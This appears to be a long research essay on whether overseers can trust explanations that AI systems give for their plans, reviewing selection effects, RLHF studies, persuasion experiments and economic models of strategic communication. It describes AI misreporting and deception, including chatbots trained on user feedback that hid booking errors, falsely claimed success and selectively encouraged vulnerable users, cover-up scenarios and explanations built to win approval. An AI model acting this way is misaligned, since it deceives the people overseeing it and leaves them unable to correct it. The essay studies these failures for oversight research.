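When the AI chooses from 50 explanations, the overseers approve nearly every plan, and the share of approved plans that are good falls back to the original one in ten, although neither the plans nor the overseers have got worse. The overseers might think the AI has improved, because they now find almost every explanation convincing. If they knew how it chose its explanations, they could trust them less, but they would still approve good and bad plans at almost the same rate.

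The damage depends on how well the AI models its overseer. If its model is useless, the AI is effectively choosing among its explanations at random, and 50% of the approved plans are good however many explanations it writes. A mediocre model causes most of the harm that a perfect one would. If the AI has ten explanations to choose from and its model works for half of the plans, leaving it to pick at random for the others, about 22% of the approved plans are good.

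Several of the assumptions are doubtful, starting with the independence of the explanations. Ten explanations of one plan will probably repeat many of the same claims, and an overseer who objects to putting any chemical in the lake will reject all ten. If either every explanation of a plan worked or none did, the figure would stay at 50%. In an intermediate case, half of the bad plans have flaws that no wording can hide, and each explanation of the other bad plans works with probability 0.2, which keeps the overall rate for bad plans at 0.1. The figure then falls only to about 18%, even with 50 explanations.

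The calculation also assumes that the overseers decide from one explanation without asking questions, and that the AI can use any explanation that works. If every statement had to be true, the AI would have fewer explanations to choose from, but it could still give the selective account of the mussels. The last assumption is that the AI seeks approval for every plan it draws up, good or bad. If it discarded its bad plans first, a larger share of the plans it submitted would be good.

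### Asking for another plan

What overseers do after a rejection matters a great deal. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* uses the same figures for a different problem. Developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, 90% of which produce a misaligned one. Their test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developers discard every system that fails and train a new one with another idea, the first system to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead include the test in the training objective, and a misaligned system needs only a slight change to pass, the chance is probably about 10%.

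The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds" and gives the money to the first person who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase to translate. Anyone who reads Bob's poster can get a translation from ChatGPT, so his winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

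Overseers who reject an explanation of the lake plan have the same choice. They can ask for a different plan, with one new explanation that the AI did not choose for its effect. The plan they finally approve then has a 50% chance of being good, however many they reject first. Or they can keep asking for better explanations of the same plan until one satisfies them. The chance that the plan is good then falls towards 10%, as in the lower rows of the table, because the overseers are themselves selecting explanations that satisfy them, even if the AI has no overseer model.

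So selection by developers is not always harmful, but Kumar and Garrabrant's developers debug the system they rejected, which is closer to asking for a better explanation. Even developers who start over usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next. A commenter on the post also doubted that training ideas succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, most of them may fail together. Drawing new systems until one passes also doesn't make the test better at identifying aligned ones. If 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

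### Honest reports and successful cover-ups

Christiano offers a reason to doubt that selection would lead smoothly from accurate explanations to deceptive ones. He imagines an AI that accidentally breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. The AI could tell the owner, or sweep up the pieces without mentioning them. It could also make a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, perhaps by putting something else in the vase's place and denying everything, or it could buy a similar vase and invent an elaborate story to hide what happened. If the owner understood what had happened, they would like each option less than the one before it. But they won't notice anything wrong in the last case, so they will give it the best rating.

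The highly rated options therefore form two clusters, honest reports and successful cover-ups, with worse-rated behaviour between them. Christiano thinks this pattern will appear whenever people ask an AI to keep them informed and in control, because people who notice they are losing information try to get it back. The distinction between the clusters would then not be arbitrary, and many different boundaries would work for a classifier trained to tell them apart.

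One objection is that selection could not find the overseers' mistakes. Training that improves a system in small steps would have to take an honest system through a stage of clumsy deception, which the overseers would catch and punish. If this is right, the worked example leaves out a real obstacle, because it treats each explanation as an independent random draw.

The gap between the clusters is a weaker obstacle for an AI that compares complete explanations while it plans, because it can reject all the clumsy lies and choose a successful one directly. The gap also exists only where overseers notice half-hearted deception. An AI that leaves out the clams isn't penalised unless someone thinks to ask about them, so selective accounts could provide a path from one cluster to the other. Other commenters wondered whether the clusters would stay separate once behaviour could vary in many ways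 at once. Christiano agreed that he couldn't define a measure of similarity between behaviours that would keep the clusters apart. He claimed only that they earn their high ratings for fundamentally different reasons. He doesn't think the gap would reliably keep an AI in the honest cluster during training, though some people hope it will.

The difference in reasons may still be useful. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* applies it to the tampered camera. The AI normally predicts a coherent video because the camera shows a coherent world, but after tampering it does so because someone designed a fiction to look coherent. If researchers could detect that a different mechanism produced the prediction, they could flag the cover-up without knowing how it worked.

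### Predicting approval without searching for it

Christiano's other reply is that a system need not optimise its plans against the person who approves them. In his discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, he preferred an AI that mostly acts on its predictions of what a person would say. It does not search for something the person could be brought to accept. He argued that if an AI that always asks the person is safe, and people behave sensibly, this one should fail badly only when it makes an obviously bad prediction. Elsewhere he suggested having people judge individual actions, because a search over long sequences of actions is more likely to find one that would brainwash them. He also suggested applying approval to the AI's internal steps. A person would not approve of the step "look for errors in my overseer's ratings", so the AI would not take it.

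Yudkowsky doubted that the predictions would be good enough when it mattered. He asked Christiano to imagine ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the first nine answers, but to the person it is obviously wrong. An error like this could be disastrous, but no process selected it for getting past the overseer.

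Christiano's reply therefore rebuts the premise that some process selects explanations for approval, at least for planning, provided that designers can build such a system. The other two kinds of selection remain. Christiano has described how training could bring the problem back. In his example, someone who wants an AI to protect them from attack rewards it whenever they appear not to have been attacked, and the AI may learn to disable whatever would have revealed an attack. An AI could similarly learn to give explanations that win approval, without searching for a persuasive one.

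Others argue that training on approval should produce some accuracy as well as some persuasion, because overseers often reward explanations for being true. On similar grounds, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect measures of the behaviour they want, although it accepts that this also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends training on some measures and reserving others, because developers need measures they haven't trained on to check whether the training worked.

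Training could greatly improve the plans themselves. If it raised the share of good plans in the worked example from one in ten to one in two, the overseers would be much better off whatever the AI told them. If the AI gave one explanation of each plan, chosen without regard to their reaction, 90% of the plans they approved would be good. If it instead chose from 50 explanations of each plan, using a perfect model of how they would react, only about half would be good, which is no better than approving every plan unread.

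## Do systems trained on human approval become more convincing than accurate?

The worked example assumed an AI that could exploit its overseers' mistakes. Researchers can test whether training on human ratings produces such an AI by measuring how often a system is right, and how often people believe it, before and after training. If people believe it more often after training but it isn't right more often, their approval has become worse evidence that it is right.

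### Approval without improvement

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took these measurements on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, another model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The first group had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The second had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

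People are too slow and expensive to rate every output during training, so developers usually replace them with a *reward model*, a second model that imitates their ratings. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model, based on votes from a website where users compare chatbots, and a specific one, based on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. For the programs, they first observed that their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

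| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

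The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Its programs were harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded correctness, the models improved at the tasks and their mistakes fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the original reward caused the problem.

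The programming figures give a rough idea of how much this could worsen an overseer's decisions. Suppose, as before, that overseers see 100 good plans and 900 bad ones and approve 90 of the good ones. If they approved bad plans as often as these evaluators approved wrong programs, about 25% of the approved plans would be good before training and about 17% after it. This drop is serious, though smaller than the one caused by an AI that has a perfect model of its overseer and can choose from 50 explanations.

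### The missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since challenged the result for the questions. When they tried to build on the experiment, their retrained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The training code had cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was little to learn except how to sound plausible.

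Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup with the general reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and its judge. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on something besides the missing text, which they did not identify.

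The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the specific reward. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In a version of the critique on the LessWrong forum, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The programming figures are therefore the stronger half of the original evidence.

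In a reply included in the same version, Wen and colleagues say that cutting text short is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They argue that a person with limited time can't check a long article against every answer, so a realistic judge shouldn't be able to either. The critics answer that the paper never mentions these features and presents its training as standard practice.

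The critics have the better case on that point. The question-answering experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary training does to a model whose raters can check its answers. It is stronger evidence about raters who can't, such as people overseeing a planner more capable than themselves. But the model in the experiment usually didn't know the answer and learned to bluff, whereas a superhuman planner might know exactly what its plan will do. The repaired experiment still didn't train a model that knew the answer on ratings from a judge that didn't know it, because the judge could see the passage too.

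Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had detected a deliberately corrupted model almost perfectly, but on their model it did little better than guessing. Bluffing might also explain this result. If the model had not detected that a program was wrong, its internal activity may have contained no sign of the error.

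### Learning whom to mislead

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier worked on an experiment that found worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a version of Llama 3 whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all test conversations.

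One of their four settings resembles an AI reporting to an overseer. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly to errors, and after training the chatbot mostly stopped mentioning them. It claimed the booking had succeeded, kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the user might not want to travel in such weather. The last tactic is hard to classify as a lie, but it changes what the user wants so that the chatbot no longer has a failure to report. Yudkowsky expected an AI to treat instructions that depend on its own behaviour in this way.

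In another setting, users described a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward encouragement. Even when that share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. In one demonstration, the same model gave opposite answers to two users with the same problem and slightly different personalities.

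The researchers point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. An engineer who reviews the same AI's plans every week is more like one of the chatbots' users. A check on how the AI treats people in general could miss what it has learned to say to her. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained chatbots, and showed none in the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

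The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used another AI, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the flight setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, which users would soon have discovered. But the chatbot learned a subtler form of dishonesty, talking users out of booking, which the screening model often failed to remove.

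Language models simulated all of the users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such a weakness and exploit it selectively, but not how many people have it. The researchers also admit that one of the settings, in which users enjoy the harmful thing they try, is unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Despite their doubts about the earlier study, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

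### Stated reasons after training

Williams and colleagues looked at what a suspicious overseer would hear if they asked such a chatbot to explain its advice. They gave a trained model a private scratchpad, which it had not had during training, and had it reason there before it replied. The reasoning almost never led the model to reconsider a harmful reply. It nearly always presented the reply as being for the user's own good, even when this required misreading the user's situation. Sometimes the model proposed deceiving the user for their benefit. When asked about a harmful reply afterwards, it reliably gave a harmless-sounding reason.

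The scratchpad may record the model's real reasons, in which case training on approval has produced a well-meaning manipulator. Or the model may produce the harmful reply because training rewarded similar replies, and write reasons to fit it. In that case the explanation would be unfaithful, like the reason the AI gave for choosing the lake chemical. The researchers didn't decide between these readings. They cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues as evidence that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer. Their own evidence is a set of examples from one small model, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

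Under either interpretation, the overseer learns nothing about the ratings that shaped the advice. More generally, training that rewards or penalizes a system's written reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing.

### Explanations and blind agreement

Explanations might make people agree with an AI too readily even if nobody selected those explanations for approval. Many early studies seemed to show that explanations help people make decisions with an AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in these studies the AI alone would usually have done better than the person and the AI together. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

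They therefore chose problems on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighting of the most important words in a review or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

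The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people got 89% right without them and 88% with them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out. The LSAT explanations were human-written, and one of the researchers had written an argument for every wrong answer, so when the AI was wrong, people read a competent case for its mistake.

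Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious and seeing a few of them taught people to be wary. Overseers could hope for the same effect if they can recognize some of an AI's bad plans as bad.

The researchers also had the AI argue for its second choice whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also had to work out the right answer themselves.

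More recent studies have replaced highlighted words with explanations written by language models, and their results conflict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness. People who saw only the AI's predictions relied on correct ones more than on wrong ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and people's average accuracy stayed the same.

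*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on LSAT questions:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

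These figures imply that the AI's answer was right 60% of the time, so people with a language model's explanation did better than they would have by always accepting the answer. People corrected many more mistakes with explanations, whereas they would have corrected fewer if explanations only encouraged blind agreement. They still missed over half of the mistakes.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) also found a net benefit. People answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, though some people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, in 6.6% of cases with the worst model tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, likewise describes earlier research on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

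Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and may notice where it goes wrong. The tasks can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations hurt when the AI was wrong. But their explanations were at most two sentences long and argued for the AI's answer as well as a person could. A longer explanation with a visible mistake may be more useful to an overseer than a short one where the mistake is hard to see, but selection for approval would tend to favour the short one.

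### Explaining a falsehood

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, separated the effect of a false verdict from that of a false explanation. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some people saw only the verdict, true or false, while the others also saw a reason, which GPT-3 had written by completing a sentence such as "This is FALSE because...". About half of the verdicts were wrong.

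A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

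Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations moved people's ratings 0.29 to 0.40 points further than honest ones did, in an analysis they hadn't planned. This comparison doesn't fully support the claim in their paper's title that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. The result could also arise if people's first guesses were better than chance, because honest explanations would then often confirm what people already thought and leave their ratings little room to move.

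The paper also reports that deceptive explanations worked less well on false headlines when the stated reason didn't support the verdict. One sentence in the results states the reverse, but the figure beside it and the rest of the paper match the finding as given here. The paper also mislabels one of its trivia examples. It counts the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The numbers above concern headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

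For plan approval, the most useful comparison is between a verdict alone and a verdict with an explanation. An overseer who hears only "this plan is safe" has a reason to stay cautious, and a false explanation could remove some of that caution. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI would learn to give such explanations, because the researchers told GPT-3 what to argue and selected its best outputs. GPT-3 is also several generations old.

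### How persuasive are current models?

In June 2026, a much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models against people who persuade for a living or for sport. It collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

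The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching, which let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Conversations with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and conversations with professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

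Persuading people about topics like these differs from winning approval for a plan. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the study measures how well they can do it, not whether training on approval made them tend to. The participants were not responsible for a decision, and nobody argued the other side, as a second AI does in debate experiments. Policy questions also have no agreed correct answer to check against. Moving someone ten points on an agreement scale may be harmless or even helpful, but an overseer who approves a dangerous plan has made a definite mistake.

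In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

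An explanation may therefore make an overseer feel well informed without informing them. Limiting its length might help, since a limit removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as those debaters, and a short explanation of a large plan has to leave out more.

Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters a great deal in politics but less in plan approval, where an AI needs to convince its overseers only until they approve the plan.

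### The distance to a superhuman planner

In all of these experiments with human judges, except those on political opinions and donations, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count wrong approvals. Nobody would have an answer key for a plan that only a superhuman AI can evaluate, so overseers might see their approval rate rise without being able to tell whether the plans had improved. They could compare the AI's forecasts for earlier plans with what happened, which works best when a plan's effects show up soon and can be reversed.

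The evaluators also had unusually little time, with three minutes to check an argument against a 5,000-token passage. People approving a major plan could take months, ask questions and consult specialists, and would probably catch some of the invented statistics that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. How much the extra time helps depends on whether people can find the plan's flaws by looking longer.

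The trained chatbots also differ from a superhuman planner. They had picked up habits that earned good ratings, and the evidence doesn't show them comparing many possible explanations against a detailed model of the person they were talking to. The persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did respond to what people wrote, but their advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they said. A planner that could work out which true sentence would win over a particular engineer might not need to lie or make many claims. We can't tell from these results how well that would work.

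A closer experiment would give an AI a plan that its overseers would reject if they understood its flaw. One group of overseers would read an explanation that the AI had chosen for its predicted effect on their approval, and the other would read one chosen without regard to their reaction. Both groups would take the prediction test and then decide whether to let the plan go ahead. Researchers could run this experiment now, using plans that experts understand but the overseers don't. It would at least test a system with information its judges lack, unlike the disputed question-answering experiment.

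## What can an overseer learn from an explanation designed to win approval?

Overseers who know that an AI wants their approval can learn something from its explanation without taking its word for it, just as car buyers learn something from salesmen on commission. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the listener's decision. The answer depends on whether the speaker can lie freely, can choose what evidence to produce, or can only withhold facts.

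### Discounting what the AI says

Suppose the AI can say anything without penalty and the overseers can't check it. Economists call this *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing strategy, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

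Suppose the overseers at the lake must decide how much of the water to treat. The AI knows the best share for them, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, but it always wants them to treat 10 percentage points more. If they believed its exact figures, it would add 10 to each one. It can still credibly tell them "below 30%" or "above 30%", and they respond by treating 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. For example, when the best share is 20%, the AI wants 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted only 5 points more than the overseers, it could credibly use three ranges. If it wanted 25 points more, they could learn nothing from what it said.

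According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if a sender and a receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are exactly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the sender's messages carried no information. Yes-or-no approval can come close to that second result even when interests aren't opposed. An AI that wants every plan approved will describe each one in whatever words are most likely to win approval, so its descriptions don't help overseers tell good plans from bad ones.

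The AI might offer evidence as well as words. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a speaker could sway a perfectly rational listener by choosing what evidence to produce. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full result. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

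The judge also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This knowledge keeps her from being worse off, but the investigation doesn't help her either. She is right in 70 cases out of 100 whether she follows the investigation's results or ignores them and acquits everyone.

Overseers can do better than this judge by demanding stronger evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are good, and overseers approve any plan that is at least 50% likely to be good. By choosing its tests in the same way, the AI could get all 100 good plans approved, along with 100 bad ones. If overseers insisted on 90%, it could get only 11 bad ones through. Overseers could also choose the tests themselves, which would eliminate the prosecutor's advantage.

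Overseers are best off when the AI can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that silence then counts against the speaker, and Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument around the same time. Suppose the AI can either prove what share of the clams its plan will kill or say nothing. If the overseers took silence to mean an average share, an AI with a better-than-average plan would speak up. Silence would then suggest a worse-than-average plan, so an AI whose plan was only slightly worse than average would speak up too. This continues until the overseers take silence to mean the worst possible result, and the AI might as well disclose everything.

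Milgrom's argument applies only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Overseers who have never thought about clams won't notice that the AI hasn't mentioned them. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. If an average plan has 20 relevant facts, and each is given a random score from 0 to 100 for how favourable it is, the best three will average about 90. Overseers who understand this know that the other 17 facts are no more favourable than the worst of the three, but they don't learn that one of the 17 is about dead clams.

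*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as opposite ends of a continuum. An AI's explanation of a large plan would probably contain both kinds of claim, some that overseers can't check and some that they can. They can treat the AI's silence on a subject as evidence against it only if they could have checked an answer.

### When the speaker knows far more

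In these models, the listener understands the situation in outline. The judge knows how many defendants are guilty and how often the investigation incriminates innocent people. Milgrom's buyer knows what kinds of facts the salesman has. In the cheap-talk example, the overseers know that the AI wants them to treat 10 points more of the lake than is best for them.

Overseers of a superhuman planner might not know any of this. They would have no long record of how often such plans turn out well, they couldn't list the facts a complete explanation should contain, and they might be wrong about what the AI wants. If they thought it wanted 10 points more when it wanted 40, it would say "above 30%" every time. Believing they had already allowed for its bias, the overseers would always treat 65% of the lake, although the best share is 50% on average.

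The models also let the speaker influence the listener only by giving her information, which she uses perfectly. A real explanation can flatter, frighten or exhaust its readers, and people often rely too much even on explanations that nobody selected to win approval.

Overseers who correctly understand how an AI chose its explanation can't do worse, on average, by hearing it, since they can always ignore it. But if they ignore it, they must decide about a plan they don't understand. To benefit from the explanation, they need to be able to check it.

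### Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In it, he argued that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for people to check before they use it. His argument concerns what he calls a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to keep the world safe from later AI systems. If people can't already perform such an act themselves, in his view, the AI's plan for it must rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. He also argued that an AI whose plans they could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in that field.

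Christiano replied that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking is much easier than creating in nearly every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. People can evaluate a new computer chip by running programs on it, and they can check software far more easily if its author explains it and supplies good tests. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argued that people are bad at finding bugs but can easily confirm one if a language model points to a line of code and an input that makes it fail.

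John Wentworth also disagrees with Christiano about whether checking solutions is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guessed that if he changed his mind about this, most of his other views about AI would come to match Christiano's.

Critics of Christiano's view point out that someone outside a field often doesn't know what to ask. A customer can see that an app works but not that it has a security hole, and stating exactly what "secure" means can take as much work as writing the program. Experts miss errors too. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before someone found the error. Kempe had made an honest mistake, and a plan written to deceive its overseers would be harder to check.

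Christiano accepted that someone could design a chip that seems useful and isn't, but he thought this would be much harder than designing a useful one. He also thought that recognising a good argument against the fake chip would be easier than designing the chip. This second point depends on someone producing the argument, and for a superhuman plan, only another AI might be able to do that.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if overseers must foresee all of a plan's effects, but people approve medicines and bridges without doing that. Overseers also don't need a method that works on every possible plan. No method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running, yet programmers routinely write programs that they can prove will stop. Overseers could similarly accept only plans built to be checkable, though they would reject some good plans this way. If Yudkowsky is right,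 they would have to reject every plan powerful enough to be pivotal, but plans for clearing a lake of mussels might still pass. Neither side has evidence about plans from a superhuman AI, and Christiano's examples come mostly from fields where people can run experiments or wait for others to repeat the work.

### Which claims can overseers check?

An explanation of a plan can support its claims in several ways, which leave different things for the overseers to take on trust.

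| Support for the claim | What overseers can check before approving the whole plan | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, using a simple program | That the theorem describes what they want |
| Test | The result, by repeating the test | That the test resembles the real situation |
| Prediction that resolves early | Whether it came true | That later stages will go the same way |
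| Long-range causal claim | Some individual steps | The unfamiliar steps, and how they combine |

At the lake, a formal proof could show that the pumps will never release more than a set amount of the chemical, but it couldn't show that this amount is safe for clams. A tank test would provide some evidence about that, especially if the overseers chose the tank, the water and the clams. The AI could also predict how many mussels will die in one small bay during the first week, and the overseers could stop the treatment if the prediction was wrong.

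Checking early predictions helps overseers catch honest mistakes, but an AI that wanted approval for the rest of the plan would have a strong reason to make its early predictions accurate. Early predictions also don't help overseers judge a claim that the clams will recover over the next twenty years because of changes in the algae, the fish and the water temperature. Whether the plan is acceptable may depend on such a claim, but the overseers have to choose long before they can find out whether it is true.

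### Training for checkable answers

Developers could train an AI to write answers that a weaker system can check, instead of asking overseers to check whatever it writes. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A *prover* writes a solution, and a *verifier* estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful and aim for correct, convincing solutions, or "sneaky" and aim for wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. They call a prover checkable if it always produces correct, convincing solutions and no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool the verifier.

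Like the bad-plan test, this requirement depends on whether a bad solution could also have won acceptance. But the definition covers only provers from the same family, so it offers no guarantee against a much more capable prover. Kirchner and colleagues also note that checkability may not capture everything people mean by legibility.

Training one model to be both correct and checkable can make it less often correct, a cost that researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models. A solver is trained only for correctness, and a translator rewrites its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that, at equilibrium, the translator's versions are checkable and faithful to the solver's solutions, and it reports that training was stable and avoided the tax in experiments. For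 overseers, this would mean that the planner doesn't have to give up good plans just because they are hard to explain. But the translator can't fix a bad plan, since its job is to preserve the solution it receives.

### One advocate or two

Christiano's reply about the fake chip suggests having a second AI look for faults. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, as an AI does when it explains its own plan to its overseers.

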